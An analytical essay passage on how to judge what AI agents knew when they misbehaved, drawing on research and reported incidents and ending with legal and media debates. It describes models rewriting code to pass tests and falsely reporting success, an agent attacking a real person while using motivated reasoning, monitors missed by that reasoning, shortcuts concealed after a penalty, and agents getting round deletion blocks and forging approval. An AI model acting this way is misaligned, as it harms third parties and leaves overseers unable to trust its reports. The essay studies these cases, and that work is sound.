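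Using concealment as the criterion is also a problem, because an agent can knowingly break a rule and be open about it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave a later model, Kimi K3, coding tasks with a test that conflicted with the assignment. K3 cheated in 83 of 120 episodes by rewriting its solution to pass this test. In 70 of the 83, it explained the conflict clearly and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 episodes and never explained the conflict. In one task, it made a search program return the expected answer for the exact input in the test, kept a correct method for every other input, and reported that all the tests had passed.

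K3 had clearly registered the conflict, but a check for a cover-up would have found none. A cover-up would have been strong evidence that Kimi K2 knew the developer would disapprove, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it didn't know.

The investigators classified another shortcut by Kimi K2 Thinking as poor judgement. The model had to improve the prompt that an older model, GPT-3.5, used to solve maths problems, and it could check its progress on a set of sample problems. It often wrote material specific to those problems into the prompt, which raises the score on them without making GPT-3.5 better at maths in general. It stopped doing so when it had to write down after each turn whether it was running this risk.

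Their reading is plausible, since the question may have drawn Kimi's attention to something it had overlooked. But a model that had known about it all along might also stop once it had to put it in writing. To test this, one could make Kimi write about an unrelated risk after each turn. If it carried on as before, the reminder about this particular risk had made the difference. If it stopped anyway, a sense that someone was checking might have been enough.

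### Narrow and broad mistakes

The investigators take the terms "misalignment" and "mistake" from Shah and colleagues. In their version, a bad action is misaligned if the system knew it violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it.

Elsewhere in the post they say that a misaligned model causes harm intentionally, while a mistaken one causes it unintentionally because it lacks some capability. The two versions differ on harm that an agent foresees but doesn't aim at, like the loss of Alice's car when Bob burned down his garage. Suppose a coding agent deletes a colleague's files to free up disk space, knowing that the colleague wants them. Under the first version this is misalignment, because the agent acted knowingly. Under the second it is neither misalignment nor a mistake, because the agent wasn't aiming to destroy the files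 and didn't lack any capability.

Both versions count fewer things as misalignment than Shah and colleagues' longer definition, which only requires the harm to come from a reason inside the system that the designers wouldn't endorse. Suppose training left Kimi with a preference for less work, and Kimi skips the type errors while sincerely assuming the user won't mind. Kimi didn't know it was violating the user's intent, so any harm that follows is a mistake by the investigators' definition. By the longer definition it is misalignment, because it comes from a preference inside Kimi that no designer would endorse. A few unfixed type errors do little damage, but the same preference could lead an agent to skip a safety check.

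That example is close to what the investigators found. Their first two tests were meant to establish that Kimi's behaviour was intentional and "not just a mistake", and their third gave no good evidence that it was misaligned. The behaviour therefore fits neither category, mistake or misalignment, although the definitions were supposed to cover both possibilities. Ordinary language handles this better. An employee who cuts a corner, wrongly assuming that the boss won't care, is mistaken about the boss but cuts the corner on purpose.

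The two definitions are useful for different decisions. If Kimi doesn't realise that the user minds, a clearer instruction may be enough, but if it knows, repeating the instruction probably won't help much. The narrow definition separates these two cases, so it is the right one for deciding whether to clarify the instruction. But a company deciding whether to change its training should care about a preference for less work in either case, and the narrow definition could lead it to treat the problem as a mistake and wait for a more capable model. A more capable model with the same preference might find better workarounds.

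### What "lazy" means

When the investigators call Kimi lazy, they mean that the amount of work involved predicts when it takes shortcuts. They take what they call an "intentional-stance-like view", and define motivations as simple, easily described factors that help to explain a model's behaviour across a variety of contexts. This behavioural reading of motive is more modest than a claim about the model's character, and it doesn't require anything inside the network to represent effort.

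The words "across a variety of contexts" set a demanding standard. If the number of type errors predicted workarounds in this library, but Kimi patiently translated long documents and filled in long tables, "lazy" would at most describe how Kimi handles type errors, not the model as a whole. Context mattered a lot for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the investigators say often cheated egregiously at puzzles. Prompting did little to stop it, but most of the cheating disappeared when it was playing against a human. The investigators say they would have been more concerned if it hadn't.

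Sometimes no simple factor explains much of the behaviour. In an earlier post from the same project, Aditya and Gerson asked another model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's documents included a legal review, which revealed that its main client was using the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but in none when the researchers replaced the whole review with mundane material.

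They then removed possible motives, separately and in combination. Removing the content that raised ethical concerns cut the rate of warnings to 35%, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several motives together. The recipient also affected the rate, while moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made a difference only once several of the other motives were gone.

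| Recipient of the email | How often Kimi K2.5 added a warning |
|---|---|
| The company's board | 88% |
| A reporter | 29% |
| A regulator | 23% |
| Landlords | 11% |

A model that cared only about the surveillance should have warned the regulator, who might have been able to stop it, at least as often as it warned the board. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company was part of the explanation. An accurate account of Kimi's motives here therefore lists several factors, some of which matter only in combination. Someone might conclude that Kimi has no underlying motive and is only sensitive to context, which the behavioural definition allows. If no short description predicts what a model does in new situations, then in this sense the model has no motive that we can usefully name. It would therefore be wrong to call a model "lazy" if no short description predicted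 when it takes shortcuts.

### When one part of a network registers what another ignores

The investigators adopted this definition partly to avoid a worry they credit to Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, that a model may not have coherent, human-like motives and beliefs. It may be "split-brained", with a belief at one word of its output that it lacks at another. One circuit may also drive a behaviour while another, active at the same time, represents a negative judgement of it. Lindsey also worries that the underlying language model may be responding to factors that the Assistant, the character a chatbot presents to its users, is not aware of.

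If something like this happened in Kimi, the question "did it know that the user would disapprove?" would have no simple answer. The car in the earlier example has a mechanical version of this problem, since its detector registers a pedestrian but its braking program doesn't use the signal. Defining motives by behaviour avoids the problem for laziness, but not for misalignment, which the investigators define by what the system knew.

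A security incident in July 2026 provides evidence of a gap between what a model can state and what guides its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack the maintainer of a software project who had nothing to do with the test. The model had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools, so the model's actions couldn't affect anyone. When its full record grew too long, the model relied on a summary of its work. The researchers added up to 16 statements to this summary, suggesting or making clear that the maintainer was a real and uninvolved person. Then they either let the model carry on or asked it about the situation.

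With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25.

So evidence about harm changed what the model said when asked but hardly affected what it did, whereas an instruction changed what it did in most runs. This casts some doubt on the third-person test in the Kimi case. Kimi's answers show that it could work out what the user wanted, but not that this information was active, or had any influence, while Kimi was getting its commit through. In Chalmers's terms, the test is better evidence of a dispositional belief than of an occurrent one.

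The result also depended on the wording of the question. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Before saying that a model "knew", we should check that it gives the same answer to several versions of the question.

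If one circuit in Kimi did register the user's disapproval, Kimi would count as knowing about it in the broad sense required for informed oversight. The narrower test from the pizza case, whether the system was using the fact when it acted, seems better for deciding whether the workaround was a mistake. Researchers could strengthen the circuit and see whether the workarounds stop, then suppress it and see whether they become more common. If neither change had any effect, the circuit did not influence the workarounds, and it would be misleading to say that Kimi went ahead in spite of the user's disapproval.

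### Reasoning towards a convenient belief

A further difficulty is that Mythos 5 often gave arguments for the belief that made its attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its responses, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI or a planted character, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument the researchers saw favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable models from the same company made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

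They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions depend partly on whether acting on them would help complete the task. They note that their evidence for this is indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

If Mythos 5 believed at the time that its target was simulated, the attack was a mistake under the narrow definition, because the model didn't realise that it would harm anyone. Under DeepMind's broad definition it was misaligned, like the self-deceived stock trader. The broad definition works better here, because a false belief that a system adopts for convenience is a poor excuse, and better information may not correct it, as the 16 additions showed.

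Anthropic has described other incidents in which the source of the false belief was clearer. Operators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave it access to the open internet. A model that acts on such a statement has been misinformed, and any harm it causes looks much more like a mistake. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's analysis found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated, so the operators' error may be only part of the explanation.

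### What written reasoning can show

Model forensics depends heavily on the chain of thought. Much of the post's argument for this comes from Rohin Shah. Even if a monitor could use a model's chain of thought to correctly answer any yes-or-no question about its behaviour, investigators would still need to think of the right question. Few people would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.5 had mistaken the defamatory claims for a planted attack. Reading its reasoning suggested the idea, which experiments could then test.

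This makes the chain of thought more limited evidence than a witness's account. Kimi's remark that the errors would be a lot of work suggested a hypothesis, and the falling rate of workarounds supported it. A remark is better evidence when the model's next step depends on it, as when a model wrote that its user was a woman and then chose the feminine form of a French verb. If the remark makes no difference to what follows, it may only be the sort of thing people write in such situations.

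Stated reasons can also be misleading about which reasons matter. In the funding experiment, Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives when it justified its actions. Removing the ethical content had the largest effect, even though ethical concern wasn't the motive it cited most often.

The timing of written reasoning can also mislead. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* uses probes to find cases where a model already "knows" its final answer (the paper's quotation marks) but keeps writing out reasoning. Stopping the model at that point cut the text by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. Here "knows" seems to mean that a probe can read the eventual answer from the activations, whether or not it is correct. Reasoning written after this point can't have produced the answer, though it could still have changed it.

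A shortcut is even harder to interpret when the model doesn't mention it. In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of cases in which it took shortcuts without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

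The penalty gave the model a reason to write less about what it was doing, but no reason to become confused. An investigator who assumed the model knew it was taking a shortcut only when its reasoning mentioned the shortcut would have reached the strange conclusion that the model was making many more honest mistakes after the penalty.

It is less clear whether the model still recognizes its shortcuts. The network may register each one as before and have only stopped writing about it. But language models do some of their thinking by writing, so training that removed the words might also have removed the recognition. Researchers could train a probe on openly discussed shortcuts and see whether it also responds to unmentioned ones. They would have to check that the probe was detecting the shortcut and not the words about it. If it did respond to the unmentioned ones, the silence would look like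 concealment, or at least like a learned habit with the same effect.

Convenient reasoning causes a similar problem for monitoring. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one incident, because the model's invalid reasoning had justified its actions. A monitor that relies on what a model writes can miss bad behaviour when the model omits its reasons, and also when it writes invalid reasoning that justifies what it does.

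### Scheming or malfunction in public reports

When a coding agent does damage outside a laboratory, people often have little evidence beyond a screenshot. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched 3.4 million posts on X from October 2025 to March 2026 for such evidence. A language model picked out 183,420 posts that might show an AI system acting deceptively or against a user's wishes. A second model, instructed to "default to mundane error" when in doubt, scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence of scheming or related behaviour. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored 5 or more.

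This rule makes the count more cautious, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning a mundane explanation seemed less plausible, but the evidence was incomplete, the behaviour was minor or the report had a credibility problem. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. On a sample of 52 posts, the scoring model agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other. The scores are therefore consistent, but the model and the reviewers judged the same posts and could all be wrong about why an agent had acted.

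Shaffer Shane and colleagues say distinguishing scheming from malfunction is perhaps the most fundamental problem in interpreting their data. They describe the boundary between being bad at following instructions and pursuing different goals as inherently blurred. Some of their cases are fairly easy to classify. When a user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, it deleted the entire contents of a drive, including years of photographs. It apparently misunderstood the instruction and ran a deletion command in the wrong place.

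In another case, an agent recognised that it was blocked from deleting files and found a way to delete them that wasn't blocked. This looks like knowing disobedience, but programmers often work around failed commands, and an agent trained on their work may treat a block as a technical fault rather than as a sign of what the user wants. A third agent, Claude, generated a message approving the release of a website, released it, and then falsely claimed that the user had written the message. It may have forged the approval, or it may have lost track of who had written which part of the conversation, which is an easy error for a system that can continue a dialogue in anyone's voice.

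An investigator with access to the original set-up, not just a screenshot, could test these possibilities. For the deleted files, they could change the error message to say that the user had forbidden deletion, and see whether the agent still looked for another method. For the website, they could label every message with its author. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also advise particular caution where the main evidence is a chain of thought, since a sentence such as "I should conceal this from the user" may not reflect what drove the output. The confessions that some agents made afterwards are no more reliable. One agent wrote that it had faked results "so you'd stop being angry", but this may just be a plausible reply to an angry user.

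The most harmful incidents were not the clearest examples of scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think limited capabilities could explain several of them, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud computing business. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that might report such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers say the rise in incidents could reflect a change in the models, wider use of agents, or a change in what people report.

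They expect incompetence to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour as models improve. That seems right for simple errors, such as misreading a request to clear a cache. But the forensics investigators expect a capable misaligned model to act where it has plausible deniability, so a better model's misconduct might look more like a malfunction, even if the model makes fewer real mistakes.

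To investigate such a case, a company would need the full transcript and a copy of the files as they were at the time. Even that may not be enough if the agent used websites or other services that have since changed, though another language model might simulate their replies. The investigators also want to test their methods on cases where they know the answer. In one experiment, a model had to repay a friend whose address contained the name "thompson". In one version, it also had secret instructions to send the money to an address with "thompsom" instead. In the other, it had no such instructions, but the researchers had changed every "thompson" in its records to "thompsom". Both versions could end in the same payment to the wrong person, and a good investigation should incriminate the model only in the first.

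## Do quotation marks change how people and courts judge a machine?

Investigators who ask what a coding agent knew usually want to fix the agent. When a machine does harm, the public and the courts ask what it knew to decide whom to blame. If people think a robot only "knew" it would cause harm, in some reduced sense of the word, they might excuse the robot or look for someone else to hold responsible.

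Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people make this distinction. They recruited 614 people in the United States and excluded those who failed an attention check or rushed the task, which left 513. Each read one of 12 versions of a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontractor called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot with artificial intelligence "who can take his own decisions". The story stated either that Jarvis knew about the pollution or that Jarvis did not. It ended either with a dry season, in which many people became seriously ill, or with heavy rain that diluted the fertiliser enough that nobody did.

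Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, wanted it and caused it intentionally. On the next screen they rated four statements: that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted, that Jarvis "knew" it, that Jarvis had information that it would be, and that Jarvis was aware of it. Stuart and Kneer expected people to blame the robot least. They also expected people to admit that the robot didn't really know if they could choose a more cautious wording.

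The table gives the share of the variation in each rating that each factor accounts for, leaving aside the effects of the others.

| Rating | Whether Jarvis knew | Type of agent | Whether people fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 18.9% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| How much blame Jarvis deserved | 21.9% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis knew | 57.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Jarvis wanted to pollute | 13.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

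Knowledge mattered far more than anything else, and about as much for the robot as for the employee. Participants rated the four statements slightly differently, but the pattern was similar for all three types of agent (p = .390). If the type of agent had no effect on which wording people preferred, differences between agents at least this large would still occur by chance 39% of the time.

### Telling people that the robot knows

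A null result like this can't prove that people use "knew" in the same sense for robots and humans. The study would probably have detected a large difference, since it had about 170 people for each type of agent and showed all four statements on one screen. But half the participants had already read in the story that "Jarvis knows this", so those who agreed that Jarvis knew may only have been repeating what they read. Similarly, people who agree that Sherlock Holmes knew who the murderer was aren't making a claim about a real detective's mind.

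It's also doubtful that participants read the quotation marks as scare quotes. When the story states that a human employee knows about the pollution, it should seem odd to say that he only "knew". Yet the wording made little difference to the ratings for the employee either. Perhaps many people took the marks for emphasis or ignored them. The phrase "had information" avoids this problem, and participants didn't favour it for the robot. This is better evidence that they weren't trying to avoid the word "knew".

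Stuart and Kneer suggest that participants may have imagined a futuristic, human-like robot, and they propose comparing it with an AI in a box and explaining in the story how that AI works. A version with a present-day chatbot could describe only what the chatbot did and what its records contained, and let participants choose the verb. The experiment also didn't vary the story's punctuation. To test whether quotation marks change people's judgements, half the participants would have to read the story with "knows" in quotation marks before deciding how much to blame Jarvis.

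When people fell ill, participants in the study blamed the robot less than the employee or the company, whether or not the robot had known. Strangely, they also blamed the knowing robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any illness, though this difference was barely statistically significant (p = .047). People usually blame human agents more when the outcome is worse.

Stuart and Kneer think the most likely explanation is that people who read about real harm want to find a human who is responsible, so they are reluctant to let a robot take the blame. Alternatively, people may use blame to teach. They might blame a robot that luckily hurt nobody so that it behaves better in future, but look for a human to correct once somebody has been hurt. A third possibility is that nobody can make an example of a robot by unplugging it. All the questions were about Jarvis, so the study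 can't show whether participants blamed the farming company or the robot's maker instead.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

Courts often have to decide what somebody knew. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), only computer programs were acting at the crucial moment. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and made most of the standing offers on it with a program that copied prices from other exchanges. In April 2017 the company changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which then stopped making offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the list of offers shrank.

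The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. By then that price came from a trading firm, B2C2. Its program normally set prices using the 20 best offers on the exchange, but when there were too few offers it used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, when it was worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

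Quoine's main defence was that the customers had bought by mistake. The law normally holds people to what they appear to have agreed, since nobody could rely on a contract if the other party could escape it by pleading a private misunderstanding. It makes an exception when one party knew that the other was mistaken. If a seller quotes a price per pound but means per piece, and the buyer realises this, the buyer can't insist on the bargain. In Singapore, actual knowledge of a mistake about a term makes the contract void. A court can also set a contract aside if one party ought to have known of the other's mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine therefore had to show that B2C2 knew, or should have known, that anyone paying 10 bitcoin was making a mistake.

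Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority of the court reasoned that the program could only do what its programmer had told it to do, so the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only somebody acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They considered everything he learned up to the time of the trades, so that a firm could not discover a mistake, leave its program running and claim ignorance.

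Maxime Boonen, the programmer and a director of B2C2, had set the fallback price mainly to keep the program running when the list was empty and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He thought a trade at that price unlikely and hadn't considered in any detail how one might come about. The trial judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed. They also thought the customers' mistake was about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

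Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought this approach required too much foresight, since Boonen could have known in advance only if he had believed that every possible trade at his price would be a mistake. Mance, who wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening that night. He found the answer obvious, because early the next morning Boonen had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight, since it showed what Boonen thought after the trades, and his surprise suggested that he hadn't planned them. Mance thought the email showed that B2C2 had recognised the error as soon as a human looked, and he considered it unconscionable for the company to keep the money.

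The majority reasonably replied that both sides had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to review the results. Imagining a human who checks each trade would therefore give them a protection they hadn't bargained for. But Mance's test seems closer to the purpose of the rule, which is to stop people from profiting from errors they can see. The majority's test lets a firm profit from an obvious error if nobody was watching the trades.

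Neither side asked whether the program itself knew anything, and the judges didn't claim direct access to Boonen's mind. Under Singapore law, a court can infer actual knowledge from the circumstances, including what a reasonable person would have known, and someone who deliberately ignores the obvious counts as knowing it.

### When nobody wrote the price

The majority limited their reasoning to "deterministic" programs, which they defined as always giving the same output for the same input. A trained neural network with fixed weights can also meet this definition, if nothing in its set-up is random. The reasoning depends more on the judges' other description of B2C2's program, that it did just what its programmer had told it to and couldn't develop responses of its own. Boonen had typed in the number 10, so the court could ask him why he chose it.

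Suppose instead that B2C2 had trained a network to make money. During training, the network learned to quote absurd prices whenever the list of offers ran out, because the only buyers then were malfunctioning programs. Nobody at the firm thought of this strategy. If a court asked the developers why the network quoted 10 bitcoin, they could answer only that they had rewarded profit. Under the majority's test, the firm would probably keep the money, even though its system had learned to exploit the kind of mistake that the law is supposed to protect people from.

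An intervention might show that the network was using information about the buyers' errors, but a court would still have to decide whether that information counts as the firm's knowledge. The trial judge expected the law to develop on this point, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Mance's test would be easier to apply to such a network, because it depends on what a reasonable trader would have recognised, not on what anyone intended when building the system.

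### Standards without machine intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want the law to avoid questions about a machine's state of mind. They worry that if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by replacing employees with programs that have none. They offer two remedies already familiar in law. Courts can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or judge conduct against an external standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anybody intended. Either way, the people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible.

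The first remedy gives "intends" a technical meaning that differs from ordinary usage. It would cover even foreseen side effects, such as the loss of Alice's car when Bob burned down his garage. American law on intentional harms already treats someone who is substantially certain of a result as if they had wanted it. A court using this presumption wouldn't need to measure an intention quotient or look for a goal inside a network.

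Ayres and Balkin apply the approach to defamation. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They think it makes no sense to ask whether a chatbot acted with malice when it invented a list of crimes for a politician. They also reject a comparison with a careless journalist, because a language model doesn't research a topic before it publishes. They prefer to treat the model as a product with a defective design. Its developers would have to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and warn users. A person who prompts a model to produce defamatory material about a public figure, true or not, and publishes the result would still be acting with actual malice.

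Copyright law raises a similar problem. In the United States, damages can reach $150,000 per work when the infringement is "willful", and in their view a language model can't will anything. They would let a company claim fair use only if it had taken reasonable steps to reduce copying, such as filters that block output closely resembling the training material.

They have two arguments for this, and the better one doesn't depend on whether machines have intentions. What a human speaker actually knew matters in law partly because people who fear an unfair lawsuit may keep quiet, which would harm public debate. Programs don't fear lawsuits and have no political liberty to protect. This would be true even if researchers found states in a network that met every condition for intention.

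The machine's knowledge matters less under this proposal, but it is still relevant, because whether a design is reasonable depends on what the designers could have done instead. Suppose a model's activations showed that it had no information about a person, and the company could have used this signal to stop the model from inventing crimes for that person. Ignoring the signal would look more careless than having no way to tell. The approach suits claims for damages better than disputes like Quoine's. Ayres and Balkin say that someone whose AI agent makes a contract can't object that they didn't know what it was doing, but they don't discuss what happens when the other side's program is exploiting an error.

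In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue for keeping the word "intentional" for some conduct by AI systems. They cite experiments in which agents persist with goals and form strategies that nobody gave them, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat such conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. This wouldn't make the system a legal person, but it could preserve the difference between a system that causes harm through a simple fault and one that works around every obstacle to cause it. Courts would, however, need a kind of expert evidence that researchers still argue about, and Ayres and Balkin hoped to avoid that burden.

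### "Going rogue"

The choice of words became a public dispute in August 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that agents in its tests took harmful actions against real people and organisations, and journalists wrote that the agents had "gone rogue". The headline on Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* put "rogue" in quotation marks but not "deception". If anything, "deception" needs them more, because deceiving someone normally requires trying to make them believe something false, while an agent can exceed its permissions without believing anything.

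The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that such language makes AI systems harder to control. Ahmed (2026) reports in *‘Going rogue’* that Seth accepted that people naturally use it because the systems are so complicated, but thought it "carries a lot of risk". Ahmed adds that the language suits the companies, because if the public thinks agents act autonomously, the people who built them seem less responsible. He borrows the AI researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering", which she used for the way designers, deployers and customers can each blame somebody else.

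Seth also said of a case involving Anthropic that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That may be fair when operators have wrongly told a model that it is in a simulation. It fits the British tests less well, because the institute reported that the behaviour had appeared "without specific prompting", which was what worried the testers.

The argument grew when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay about another incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He called successive groups of agents "civilizations". According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*, the economist Christian Catalini replied that the model hadn't wanted to escape, and that people should look at the incentives of companies racing each other. Patel answered that avoiding the language of intention had no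 value when the behaviour made no sense without it.

Roberts's *Why AI Isn't Conscious* records Seth's replies to sentences in Patel's essay. Patel wrote that the agents had probably felt as if they were banging their heads against a wall for a week, and Seth answered that they don't experience time or anything else. When Patel called them giddy with excitement, Seth answered that agents don't feel emotions, think, want things or figure things out. These answers don't distinguish feeling from wanting. Giddiness is a feeling, and nothing in the agents' behaviour requires one. But wanting something doesn't require a feeling on either of the main readings, so Seth would need a separate argument to show that agents don't want things.

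It's hard to describe what agents do without some of this vocabulary. Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* argues that the agents were neither ambitious nor loyal, but then explains their behaviour by "the goal they were tasked to pursue". Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human-like descriptions because they predict behaviour better. Someone who expects agents to act roughly like people would expect some to cooperate, form hierarchies or refuse to take part, while someone who thinks of them only as programs would need a new explanation for each behaviour. Goedecke compares this to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which makes no claim about anyone's feelings. But the predictions are only as good as the comparison with people, which would also lead us to expect hesitation or guilt where there may be none.

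Bender and Inie (2026) had already argued in January, in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, that mental vocabulary hides the people who build and use these systems. They reject even the word "mistake". They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who advised programmers in 1976 to call a program's main loop "G0034" instead of "UNDERSTAND" and see whether they can persuade anyone that it implements understanding. This is good advice for researchers who label parts of a network, and it resembles renaming the "known answer" features B. It is less useful to a reporter, who has to tell readers what happened.

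In September the Associated Press, whose style guide many newsrooms follow, told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026) quotes its advice to explain instead what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. A Russian news report, *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* (2026), collected objections. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic thought that a style guide shouldn't draw such confident metaphysical conclusions. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the agency's own review of a *Transformers* film had described the robot Optimus Prime in human terms. He wanted the rules to distinguish convenient descriptions of behaviour from literal claims about inner experience. Shevlin had himself co-written a 2019 article urging care with psychological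 terms in AI.

The critics' claim that this language shifts blame away from companies is plausible, and researchers could test it by having one group read that an agent "went rogue" and another that it "took actions its operators had not authorised", then asking both how much they blame the company. Stuart and Kneer's odd result suggests that the effect may be weaker when the harm is serious, if people then look for a responsible human. Describing a machine's aims also doesn't excuse its owner. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible even if the dog wanted to bite the postman, and an employer responsible even if the employee intended to cheat a customer.
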